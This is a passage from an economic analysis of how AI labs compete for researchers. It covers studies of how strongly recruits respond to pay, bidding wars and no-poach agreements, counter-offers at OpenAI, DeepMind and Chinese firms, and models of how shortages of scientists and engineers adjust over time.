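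The way an employer pays can also affect who joins. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens. Safelite had paid by the hour, so fast workers earned no more than slow ones and the fastest had reason to look elsewhere. In 1994 and 1995, it switched to paying for each piece of work, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly the old wage. This let fast workers earn more without making the job more attractive to slow ones.

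Output per worker rose 20% to 36%, depending on the comparison. Lazear attributed more than half of the increase to the same people working harder, and some of the rest to hiring and keeping more productive workers. According to Guiteras and Jack, a later version of the study, from 2000, attributed about half of the gain to changes in who worked there.

A flat pay rise can't separate good workers from bad the way Safelite's piece rates did, because it is worth as much to a weak recruit as to a strong one. AI labs would struggle to copy Safelite, though, because they can't count a researcher's output the way a manager counts windscreens. Very large offers to a few chosen people reward past reputation instead.

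### Evidence from American job sites

Data from job sites cover more skilled work. Marinescu and Wolthoff (2015), in *Opening the Black Box of the Matching Function*, analysed more than 60,000 vacancies that employers in Chicago and Washington posted on CareerBuilder, a large job site. About a fifth stated the pay. The better-paid jobs received fewer applications, which at first sight suggests that higher pay put people off.

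The pattern reversed when Marinescu and Wolthoff compared jobs with the same title. Jobs that paid 10% more got about 7% more applicants, and those applicants had more education and experience. The first comparison had mixed senior and junior jobs. Comparing pay and applications across AI labs could mislead in the same way if one lab mostly advertises for senior researchers and another for graduates. Even among jobs with the same title, employers that pay more may be more attractive for other reasons, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment.

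In *Wage Information and Applicant Selection*, Balgova, Hensel and colleagues (2023) randomly added pay information to real job advertisements. Jobs with a 10% higher wage had about 7% more applicants when the advertisement stated the pay, and 6% more when it did not, so job seekers can apparently guess a good deal about pay from the rest of an advertisement. Stating the pay attracted applicants with better non-cognitive skills but about the same cognitive skills.

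These figures measure applications rather than hires, which are what employers care about. *Estimating Labor Market Power* (Azar, Berry and Marinescu, 2022) used CareerBuilder data and a method meant to separate the effect of pay from other differences between jobs. It estimated a firm-level elasticity of 4.8, more than twice the Mexican figure. The elasticity for the market as a whole was only 0.5, so most of what one employer gains by paying more seems to come from other employers.

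*Bidding for Talent* (Roussille and Scuderi, 2026) is the closest of these studies to AI hiring. It uses data from a job platform for full-time American technology workers and estimates that companies pay these workers 19.5% less than they are worth to the company. In a simple model of an employer with some power over wages, that gap implies an elasticity of about 4.

These workers consider more than pay when choosing a job. In an earlier version of the study, Roussille and Scuderi found that the average worker would accept 12.3% less pay for a job that was one standard deviation better in other ways. Workers also disagreed widely about which companies were better. An employer that offers 10% more than its rivals will therefore win some candidates but lose others who prefer to work elsewhere.

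### What an extra hire costs

An elasticity of 2 means a 10% rise in pay increases acceptances by about 20%. As with Lab A, the cost of those extra hires depends heavily on whether existing staff get the same rise.

Suppose a lab employs L researchers at a wage of w, and the elasticity is η. Adding one researcher increases the team by a fraction 1/L, so the lab must raise pay by a fraction 1/(ηL), or w/(ηL) in dollars. If all L existing researchers also get the rise, it costs w/η in total. Adding the new person's own wage gives

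cost of an extra hire = w × (1 + 1/η)

With an elasticity of 2, each extra researcher adds w × (1 + 1/2), or 1.5 times the wage, to the wage bill. For example, if a lab has 100 researchers at $1 million each, a 1% pay rise lets it employ 102 at $1.01 million. Its wage bill increases by about $3 million, or $1.5 million per extra researcher. A 10% rise lets it employ 120 at $1.1 million, and the increase is $1.6 million per extra researcher. The figure is higher because the formula is exact only for very small changes.

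The lower the elasticity, the more an extra hire costs.

| Basis of the estimate | Elasticity | Cost of an extra hire when pay is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government jobs, acceptances only | 1.07 | $1.93 million |
| Mexican government jobs, applications and acceptances | 2.15 | $1.47 million |
| American technology workers | about 4.1 | $1.24 million |
| American job site, all occupations | 4.8 | $1.21 million |

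The formula assumes that the whole team eventually grows in line with the rise in acceptances. In a single year, the cost per extra hire can be far higher. Suppose the lab with 100 researchers normally hires ten people a year, and a 10% pay rise increases that to 12. If everyone gets the rise, the lab spends $10 million more on its existing staff and $3.2 million more on recruits. That is $13.2 million for two extra people, or $6.6 million each, though the lab may recover some of that if fewer people leave.

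If the lab raises pay only for recruits, the two extra people cost $1.6 million each. If it can identify those two and raise only their offers, they cost $1.1 million each, which is why secret individual offers are appealing.

Ordinary technology companies may not bid for individuals in this way. Roussille and Scuderi tested models of how companies on the platform set pay, and rejected those in which companies tailor offers to each worker's alternatives. A model in which every worker is paid roughly the same percentage less than they are worth fitted the data better. Individual bidding may therefore be mostly limited to the few people a lab considers worth the effort.

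### Researchers who already have well-paid jobs

The frontier labs compete hardest for perhaps a few hundred specialists, who have little in common with the people in these experiments. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied. Suppose a researcher at a rival lab would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares by leaving. Raising an offer of $1 million a year by 10% adds only $400,000 over four years, and the researcher may become willing to move only when an offer covers the whole loss. An elasticity of 2 describes that choice poorly because it implies a steady response to each small rise.

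Labs also approach many of these people directly, so the effect of pay on acceptances matters more than its effect on applications. The Mexican experiment is more useful here because its strongest evidence was about acceptances. But a lab that normally recruits three such people a year would gain less than one more from a 20% increase. With so few cases, it can't learn much from its own hiring about how strongly researchers respond to pay.

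There is some evidence that successful scientists move for money. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) studied star scientists' moves between American states and found a long-run elasticity of 1.8 with respect to personal income taxes. States that let scientists keep more of their pay attracted more of them. The response to corporate taxes was about as strong, which suggests that scientists also follow employers. The income-tax elasticity is close to the Mexican figure, but it measures moves between states rather than acceptances of one employer's offers.

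Good AI researchers probably need good offers too, whatever the exact elasticity. But the pay a researcher can demand depends on what other labs believe about that person, so higher pay also attracts people with inflated reputations. The gain in ability may also be smaller than in Mexico, where applicants varied widely, because nearly everyone on a frontier lab's shortlist is already very able.

High pay is less likely to mislead candidates about the job than it was in Uganda, because many AI researchers know people at several labs. It may still attract some people who come mainly for the money, as Dario Amodei reportedly fears at Anthropic. The Zambian results suggest that a lab can limit this problem by hiring only the most capable applicants, if it can identify them.

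The Mexican estimate also applies only if other employers leave their pay unchanged. That is a reasonable assumption for 350 government jobs in poor rural areas, but much less so for AI labs, as OpenAI's response to Meta's recruiting suggests.

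## How rival employers respond to a higher offer

An offer attracts a researcher only while it beats what rivals would pay, and money already received is no reason to stay. In 2024, Google signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) reports in *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* that Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later.

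### When both labs raise pay

Suppose two labs each employ five researchers at $1 million a year, and each researcher's work is worth $3 million a year to either lab. If one lab raises pay to $1.5 million and the other doesn't, three researchers move to the better-paying lab. The table shows each lab's staff and its annual gain after salaries.

| | Lab B pays $1 million | Lab B pays $1.5 million |
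|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pays $1 million** | A: 5 people, $10 million; B: 5 people, $10 million | A: 2 people, $4 million; B: 8 people, $12 million |
| **Lab A pays $1.5 million** | A: 8 people, $12 million; B: 2 people, $4 million | A: 5 people, $7.5 million; B: 5 people, $7.5 million |

Lab A does better by raising pay whatever Lab B does. It gains $12 million instead of $10 million if Lab B keeps pay the same, and $7.5 million instead of $4 million if Lab B raises pay too. Lab B faces the same choice, so both raise pay. Each ends up with the five researchers it started with and $2.5 million less, and the researchers collect the combined $5 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

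Raising pay from $1.5 million to $2 million alone would increase a lab's gain from $7.5 million to $8 million, so both labs do it and end up gaining $5 million each. Going to $2.5 million alone would bring in only $4 million, so neither lab has a reason to try it. But if one did so anyway, perhaps because it overrated the researchers, the other would lose less by matching the offer than by letting three researchers leave. After that, neither could cut pay alone without losing staff, so one overconfident bidder can keep pay high at every lab.

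A raise is also worth less the sooner the rival matches it. The first lab to raise pay to $1.5 million gains $2 million a year until its rival matches, and is then $2.5 million a year worse off than before the raise. A lab that expects a counter-offer within days has little reason to raise pay first. But if moving is a nuisance, the three recruits may stay after the rival matches, leaving the first lab with its larger team.

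### Agreements not to compete

Both labs in the table would be better off if they agreed not to approach each other's staff. Several large technology companies made such agreements in the 2000s. In September 2010, the American government reached a settlement with six of them: Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive…* lists the deals. Apple had separate deals with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had one with Intel. Google also promised not to approach Intuit's staff. Under these deals, the companies agreed not to "cold call", or contact people who hadn't applied for a job. The settlement barred them for five years from any agreement that restricted competition for employees.

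Technical staff also sued, and the case revealed messages between executives, many of which the judge quoted in her ruling (Koh, 2014, *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*). George Lucas, whose film company Lucasfilm had a similar deal with Pixar, said "we cannot get into a bidding war with other companies" because Lucasfilm's margins were too thin. Pixar's president, Ed Catmull, said poaching "messes up the pay structure". Adobe's chief executive feared that without a deal, Steve Jobs of Apple would lure away Adobe's best people with "extraordinary packages". eBay's chief executive complained that Google was "driving up salaries across the board", and about a year later Google added eBay to its do-not-call list.

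These employers expected competition to raise pay even for people who never received an offer, because they considered colleagues' pay when setting salaries. A high offer to one engineer could therefore lead to raises across the department. A former Apple recruiter testified that comparison with the rest of the team mattered most in setting a new employee's salary. Adobe told managers always to consider fairness between colleagues before making a counter-offer. Intel's personnel department noted in about 2004 that premiums for new hires had pushed up the company's salary ranges.

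The agreements held salaries down by 5.6% on average, according to *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024). Gibson used salaries that employees had reported to Glassdoor, and compared the colluding companies with similar ones before and after a government investigation ended the agreements in 2009. This comparison measures the effect of the agreements if the two groups' salaries would otherwise have moved together. An earlier version of the study estimated 4.8%, so the exact figure depends somewhat on the method. Salaries were lower for both existing staff and newer recruits, according to The New Daily (2026), and stock bonuses were lower too.

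The loss came to about $28,000 per worker over five years, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. That is consistent with a salary of around $100,000. Workers lost at least $3.1 billion in total, while the companies paid $435 million in damages. Koh rejected one settlement of $324.5 million as too low and later approved $415 million, or about $5,800 for each of more than 64,000 workers, according to Fox Business' *Judge approves $415 million settlement in suit alleging Apple, Google colluded*.

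Gibson's estimate probably understates how much full competition affects pay. The agreements covered only some pairs of companies, and they banned recruiters' calls but not hiring, so an Apple engineer could still apply to Google. The estimate also covers ordinary technical staff. Bidding for a few well-known researchers could affect their pay much more, but the no-poach case doesn't measure that effect.

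### Google's raise and Netflix's individual pay

Facebook was not part of the agreements, and it recruited heavily from Google. In 2007, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin announced that any employee with an offer from Facebook would receive a counter-offer within an hour. When Facebook's recruiters began calling one of Google's engineering teams the next year, a Google adviser wanted a truce, but Facebook refused.

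Koh noted one Google employee's warning that counter-offers were impossible to keep secret. Recipients told their colleagues, and told the competitor in the hope of a better bid, which helped the competitor recruit more people from Google. Alan Eustace, a senior vice president, argued that Google should stop treating each case separately and set pay so that nobody could easily get a better offer elsewhere.

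In November 2010, Google raised salaries by 10% for its roughly 25,000 employees and gave each of them $1,000 (Weintraub, 2010, *Google announces big raises and bonuses for all employees*). If the average salary was $100,000, the raise cost about $250 million a year. Most of that went to people who had no plans to leave. Laszlo Bock, Google's head of personnel, saw the expense as an advantage over rivals. Start-ups "don't have the cash flow to match", he wrote, and other big companies had thinner margins or worried too much about fairness between employees.

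Bock's plan depended on rivals being unable to afford the same raise, unlike the labs in the two-lab game. A raise keeps its effect if only one employer can afford it. But a start-up without cash can still offer shares, as Facebook could before its listing in 2012, and a 10% raise does little to counter an offer of shares that might rise tenfold.

Netflix sets pay person by person. Its original culture guide, *Reference Guide on our Freedom & Responsibility Culture*, listed "Pay Top of Market" as one of seven principles. In the current version, *The Best Work of Our Lives*, Netflix promises each employee their "personal top of market". Managers estimate this from what the person could earn in a similar job elsewhere and what Netflix would pay to keep or replace them. Netflix has no pay bands or annual pool for raises, and can adjust someone's pay whenever the market for their work changes.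 Employees choose how much of their pay to take as share options, which vest immediately, so they don't forfeit any by leaving.

Netflix tries to pay employees what outside offers would be worth, so they have little reason to collect them. This policy depends on managers judging each person's market value correctly. Netflix also has a rule that managers should let go of anyone they wouldn't fight to keep, because otherwise it would be paying top rates to people who no longer deserve them.

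Employers can't all outbid each other. If two companies both promised to beat the best outside offer, they would keep raising pay until one gave up. Netflix avoids an open-ended promise by also considering what it would cost to replace the employee.

### OpenAI and DeepMind in 2015

The frontier labs were bidding against each other for staff even before OpenAI was publicly announced. On December 11, 2015, about two hours before the announcement, Sam Altman emailed his co-founder Elon Musk that he had heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman believed the mission motivated them all, but thought a raise would show that OpenAI would look after them. The emails became public in a later lawsuit between the two men.

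OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counter-offers. They also received a small stake in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. Some could still get far more elsewhere. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

Two months later, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked how far OpenAI should go for two outside candidates, one of whom was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me", Musk replied. He added that OpenAI could revisit existing staff's pay later if the offers upset them. Musk argued that DeepMind would win unless OpenAI had the best people. This is the usual argument for top pay today. If falling behind means losing almost everything, a lab should keep bidding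 well past the point where a researcher would ordinarily earn back their salary. DeepMind could reason the same way, in which case both labs would keep bidding.

By contrast, OpenAI kept members of its founding team with a raise that left them far short of their best alternatives, so the raise may have served more to reassure them than to compete on pay. But these researchers had already chosen to help start a laboratory, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a typical recruit would do.

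### How the labs responded in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's counter-offers have grown much larger since then. To keep people from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, it reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra shares (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

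In August 2025, after Meta had hired more than 20 of OpenAI's staff, OpenAI raised pay more widely. It awarded special bonuses to about 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Engineers were due hundreds of thousands of dollars and top researchers several million. Altman attributed the decision to "movement in the market", according to *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025).

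The bonuses were more selective than Google's raise, and OpenAI is paying them in quarterly instalments over two years. Someone with a $4 million bonus would receive $500,000 a quarter and give up $2 million by leaving after a year. A rival would have to make up that loss, as it would for unvested shares.

OpenAI's British accounts show that its 110 employees there received an average of about £2.32 million each in 2025, more than double the 2024 average, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026), in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励*. Nearly two thirds of that was shares. Competition is probably not the only cause of the rise, because the company's value and mix of staff also changed.

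Labs match each other's employment terms as well as pay. In April 2025, OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' equity starts to vest from the usual 12 months to six. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change that summer, and OpenAI dropped the wait entirely in December, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that ending the wait would encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Once every lab drops the wait, doing so no longer makes any of them more attractive to recruits than the others.

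Selling shares has become easier too. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). People who have already sold millions of dollars in shares may care less about the next bonus, whichever lab offers it.

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has tried to slow its rivals down instead of outbidding them. Nolan reported that it holds some researchers to non-compete clauses, which stop them from joining a rival for six to 12 months after they leave. They receive their normal salary during that time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no such clauses.

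A non-compete that delays a researcher's move by a year can matter more than a large counter-offer. If other groups would find the same improvement within three months, a researcher who brings it to a rival after 12 months brings nothing new. The rival also can't use the researcher for an urgent project. DeepMind pays the researcher a year's salary for no work, and the field loses a year of their output. Non-competes may also put off good candidates, who know they might want to leave one day.

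Anthropic, for its part, has refused to match individual offers.

### Rising pay in China

In China, employers are also bidding up pay for researchers who aren't stars. An ordinary researcher who trains AI models now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million the year before, according to the financial site 华尔街见闻. Its article, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, relies mostly on unnamed employees and recruiters. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, such interns averaged about 10,000 yuan a month.

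ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used to be the most generous bidder for AI talent, but then Tencent began to bid heavily. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI team, Seed, within about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). In late 2025, ByteDance responded by increasing its budgets for bonuses and raises and lifting the pay limits at every grade. It later gave its AI staff a way to sell the special shares they receive.

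ChinaTechNews reported that in late 2025 a large technology company offered triple pay to core engineers at leading start-ups, and the start-ups then raised their own packages to about 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) to keep staff. Recruiters now consider anything below 20 million yuan too little to tempt a senior researcher away from DeepSeek. One recruiter said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another start-up, had kept their staff far better than the large companies had.

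Some employers try to keep rivals from responding. 华尔街见闻 reported that one AI company pays graduates a signing bonus of three months' salary if they start within a week, two months' if they start within two weeks, and nothing after three. Some graduates take an offer from one company to its closest competitor, which may offer more without interviewing them. The competitor is then relying on the first company's assessment, which may have been wrong.

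An employee of one large company described a plan to approach the ten most important people at a competitor. Those who wouldn't move would get help finding investors for their own start-ups, because that would also weaken the competitor. This is more direct evidence that employers sometimes bid to hurt a rival than any from American labs, but it comes from one anonymous person.

ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. This is expensive, and if capable researchers are scarce, it also ties some of them up in duplicated work.

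### Who gains when employers match offers

Researchers gain the most when labs bid against each other. In the two-lab game, all the extra money the labs spend on bidding goes to them. Gibson's study found the same effect in reverse, as pay fell when employers stopped competing. Shareholders pay for the higher salaries, and the labs' customers get nothing extra if no researcher changes labs.

That last result depends on researchers being equally valuable to both labs. Suppose instead that someone's work is worth $3 million a year at their present lab and $5 million at another with more computing power. The present lab will match offers up to $3 million, so the other can win by paying slightly more. The researcher moves, and their work is worth $2 million a year more. If the values were reversed, the present lab would match every sensible offer and the researcher would stay, with a raise. Matching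 can therefore put people where their work is worth most, even when most counter-offers lead to no move.

Bidding doesn't always send a researcher to the employer with the best use for them. A small company may have a better project but no cash, and Bock wanted Google's raise to exploit that. A lab that bids to weaken a rival may also hire people it has no good use for.

Matching also makes an outside lab's mistakes more expensive. Suppose two researchers look equally good from outside, but one is worth $3 million a year to any lab and the other $1 million. Their current employer has seen their work and knows which is which. If a rival offers each of them $2 million, the employer matches the offer for the better researcher and lets the other go, so the rival pays $2 million for work worth $1 million. When an employer declines to match, as Apple did when Meta hired Ruoming Pang, the new employer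 should at least ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as the old employer having less use for the person's skills or the person wanting to leave anyway.

A researcher's move can benefit the field even if the hiring lab's advantage doesn't last. Much of what researchers know about training large models is not written down, and they take it with them when they change jobs. When Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, the move cost ByteDance tens of millions of yuan at most and quickly improved its work on models that handle images and video, according to 华尔街见闻. Alibaba lost some of its lead, but both companies then knew how to do this work.

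## Whether higher pay increases the number of capable researchers

A researcher who changes labs takes their know-how with them, but the field still has the same number of researchers. To make talent less scarce, high pay has to bring in new people, such as students, immigrants and scientists from other fields. Most of them need years to learn the work, so even very large raises can do little in the first year or two, though they might do a lot over a decade. Economists studied the same problem in the 1950s, when engineers were scarce.

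### Why a shortage can last while pay rises

In a textbook market, employers with unfilled jobs raise pay until they fill them or give up, which ends the shortage. Yet the United States seemed short of engineers and scientists for much of the postwar period. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense such a shortage could exist. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, called it a dynamic shortage, one that lasts because demand keeps growing while pay is still catching up.

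The mathematics is in Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. Arrow assumed that pay rises in proportion to the number of unfilled jobs. For a single occupation, this means

yearly rise in pay = k × (jobs employers want to fill − people available)

where k measures how quickly employers react. Each raise narrows the gap, because employers want fewer people at the higher pay and more people become available. New demand then widens it again. The number of unfilled jobs eventually settles at a constant level, and pay goes on rising at a steady rate.

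Suppose labs want 100 more researchers every year, and each $100,000 rise in pay attracts 20 people and leads labs to cut 30 openings. Pay then has to rise by $200,000 a year to keep the shortage from growing. If labs raise pay by $1,000 a year for each unfilled job, pay rises that fast only when 200 jobs are unfilled. If they raise it by $2,000, 100 unfilled jobs are enough. Pay rises equally fast in both cases, but it stays $400,000 below the level that would fill every job in the first case and $200,000 below it in the second.

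A lab that can't fill its vacancies at $1 million may therefore not have raised pay enough yet, so the vacancies don't prove that no salary would fill them. But in this example, a $200,000 raise attracts only 40 more people a year, so the labs go without most of the extra researchers they wanted.

Arrow's full model covers many occupations at once, because physicists, mathematicians and engineers can partly replace each other. When demand for one group keeps growing, pay usually rises for all of them, even those for which demand is flat. If labs keep hiring physicists and mathematicians, universities will probably have to pay more for them too.

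According to Kuehn and Salzman, economists who looked at pay, employment and graduation figures found little evidence of a classic shortage of engineers. Later researchers accepted that the engineering labor market adjusts more slowly than most. Training takes years and employers struggle to find substitutes, so pay can rise a long way while the market adjusts.

### How students respond to higher pay

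The economist Richard Freeman used a "cobweb" model to describe how pay and enrollment rise and fall in cycles. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the model with the founding of NASA in 1958, which suddenly increased demand for engineers. No new engineers were ready, so pay jumped. The high pay led more students to study engineering, and when they graduated about four years later, pay fell. Fewer students then enrolled, and the cycle began again.

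In the invented example below, employers suddenly want 600 more engineers. Each extra $10,000 of pay attracts 50 more people into training and makes employers want 100 fewer.

| Time | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before demand rises | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Just after | 1,000 | $160,000 |
| 4 years later | 1,300 | $130,000 |
| 8 years later | 1,150 | $145,000 |
| 12 years later | 1,225 | $137,500 |
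| Eventually | 1,200 | $140,000 |

Employers complain of a shortage for the first four years, then engineers complain of a glut. These swings happen because students expect today's pay to last. A student who realised that everyone else was enrolling too would expect $140,000 rather than $160,000.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested whether students think ahead in this way. In their model, as described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, pay depends on demand and the number of engineers, and the number of new students depends on the lifetime earnings they expect. Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about how these expectations form, including that students look only at current pay. A version with some forward-looking students fitted the American data reasonably well. Enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and students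 were less likely to start when many others had already enrolled.

This is strong evidence against the idea that technical talent is fixed whatever employers pay. But most of these engineers needed only a four-year degree. The National Academies reported that economists who discussed an earlier version of the model doubted it would work as well for people with doctorates. Doctoral students have to guess what the job market will look like many years ahead, and they may overestimate their own chances of making a breakthrough. Universities may also admit them because they need staff for a research grant, not because anyone will want to hire them afterwards. The model also left out immigration, which can bring in trained engineers within about a year.

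Employers who can't find enough good people may hire weaker ones, so the number of people with the job title can grow faster than the number who do the job well. Ryoo and Rosen counted engineers but did not measure their ability.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, concluded that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Because most research spending is pay, a significant part of any increase in American government research funding therefore goes to higher salaries. The effect was especially large for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defence. As a result, the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay their scientists more, so they can afford less research.

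For example, suppose an agency spends $100 million on 1,000 scientists and then increases its budget by 10%. If pay rises by 7%, the agency can employ only 1,028 scientists, an increase of less than 3%.

Goolsbee's scientists seem far less responsive to pay than Ryoo and Rosen's students, but both results can be right, because a new grant can only fund people who are already scientists, while students have years to respond. The labs face the same short-term limit as the government did, so much of what they add to pay this year is economic rent for people already in the field, and any new researchers it attracts will arrive later.

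### Where AI researchers went as pay rose

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on AI researchers themselves. It matches published papers to the US Census Bureau's employment records and follows 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021. It defines AI researchers as people who publish mostly on AI or a closely related subject, and "industry" as any employer outside higher education.

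The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, the inflation-adjusted annual earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million. Those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap between the two groups grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million.

The share of academics who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4%, during the 2010s and early 2020s. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to move as older ones. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later.

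Akcigit and colleagues compared the earnings of people who left universities for industry with those of people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which makes them easier to compare than people who left and people who stayed. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went to industry had grown 63% more. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%.

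The 63% is a difference in pay growth, not in the level of pay. Before moving, the people who went to industry earned about 37% less on average than those who stayed in universities, so the extra growth roughly closed that gap. Many of them may have been early in their careers, and their average pay was certainly not in the millions.

None of this shows that high pay increases the number of researchers. Everyone who moved from a university to a company was already a researcher and only changed employers. The total number of researchers did grow over these two decades, though, as the study's appendix shows.

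| | Around 2000 | Around 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry | 3,500 | 22,500 | 6.4 times |
| AI researchers in academia | 3,800 | 12,000 | 3.2 times |
| All AI researchers | 6,800 | 34,000 | 5 times |
| Scientists in all fields | 543,000 | 1,302,000 | 2.4 times |

(Some people worked in both sectors, so the first two rows can add up to more than the third.)

Companies therefore did not empty the universities, at least until about 2020. But it is hard to say how much of the growth came from pay. In the same data, the number of scientists in all fields more than doubled, including fields that never had a bidding war. AI also became much more exciting after 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed how well neural networks could recognise images. And typical pay rose far less than top pay. Men in industry averaged $120,000 in the first decade and $158,000 in the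 second, a rise of about a third, while the number of AI researchers in industry more than doubled. Either people responded very strongly to modest raises or something else attracted them. The count also includes everyone who publishes mostly on AI, and most of them could not run a project at a frontier lab.

Immigrants supplied much of the growth. American industry had about 10,500 more AI researchers in the second decade than in the first, and only about 4,300 of them were born in the United States. Another 2,300 came from China and 1,200 from India. Immigration increases the number of researchers in the United States, but it adds to the world's supply only if the people who move would have done less research at home.

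The study can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of computing power either, because the companies that paid the most also had the most chips and data. After 2017, when researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models, young academics became 46% more likely to leave for large, long-established companies, but no more likely to leave for other employers. This is consistent with their wanting computing power, but those companies could also afford the highest pay. Separating the two effects would require a university with as much computing power as a frontier lab, or a frontier lab that paid university salaries.

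The records stop in 2021, before the largest offers, and exclude share options that employees had not yet exercised. In the same records, researchers who moved to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who changed universities, though they obtained far more patents. Students and smaller labs learn from such papers, so hiring the people who write them may slow the training of new researchers.

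### The professors who left in 2026

Professors have been leaving universities faster this year, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. At least 80 current or former professors work at four leading AI companies, according to a rough count in The Atlantic, cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

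The labs are also hiring outside computer science. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. At about the same time, economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic, and economist Alexander Imas joined Google. All four are on leave from their universities.

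Hiring adds to the number of AI researchers only when it brings in someone new to AI, such as a mathematician, rather than a computer scientist who already worked on it. Recruiting from other disciplines is probably the quickest way to increase that number, because these people have already finished most of their training, but it leaves those disciplines with fewer people. The three economists, however, study how AI affects jobs and the economy, so hiring them does nothing about the shortage of people who can train models.

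Pay is part of the attraction. Tiku notes that academics earn moderate salaries compared with other elites, while a lab can offer shares in a company worth a trillion dollars. But professors and their employers also often mention computing power. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, worries that the labs' computing power, data and possible stock market listings will draw faculty away, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Anca Dragan of Berkeley said she needed DeepMind's data, computing power and budget for safety research, 爱范儿 reported.

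Professors may be more comfortable citing computing resources than pay, so these explanations deserve some suspicion. But the difference in resources is real. University labs working alone developed about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s, but less than 10% in the 2020s. A university that matched industry salaries would still lose people who want to work on the largest models.

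High pay could even reduce the supply of researchers in the long run by drawing away the professors who train them. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described to The Information a healthy cycle in which professors spend time in industry and bring what they learned back to their students. Gonzalez now expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up its resources and return to working with graduate students who have very little equipment. Of the earlier leavers, 70% were still in industry after five years, which suggests that this fear is reasonable.

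New AI PhDs are also increasingly choosing industry over academia. In 2011, about 41% went into industry and about 42% into academia, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by 爱范儿. By 2022, about 71% went into industry and about 20% into academia.

A professor with five doctoral students who each take five years produces one new researcher a year. If that professor leaves for a decade, the field could lose up to ten researchers. The true loss is probably much smaller, since most of those students would find another supervisor and the labs also train people. Any loss will appear only years later, when the students who never started would have graduated.

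### How many people can lead a large training run

People who say talent is scarce often cite a small number of qualified researchers. According to TheBlaze, the entrepreneur Naveen Rao said there were perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" with the expertise to train the most advanced models. A recruiter quoted by 华尔街见闻 said about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. When ByteDance began recruiting core researchers systematically in 2024, its list had a few hundred names, one of its personnel staff said.

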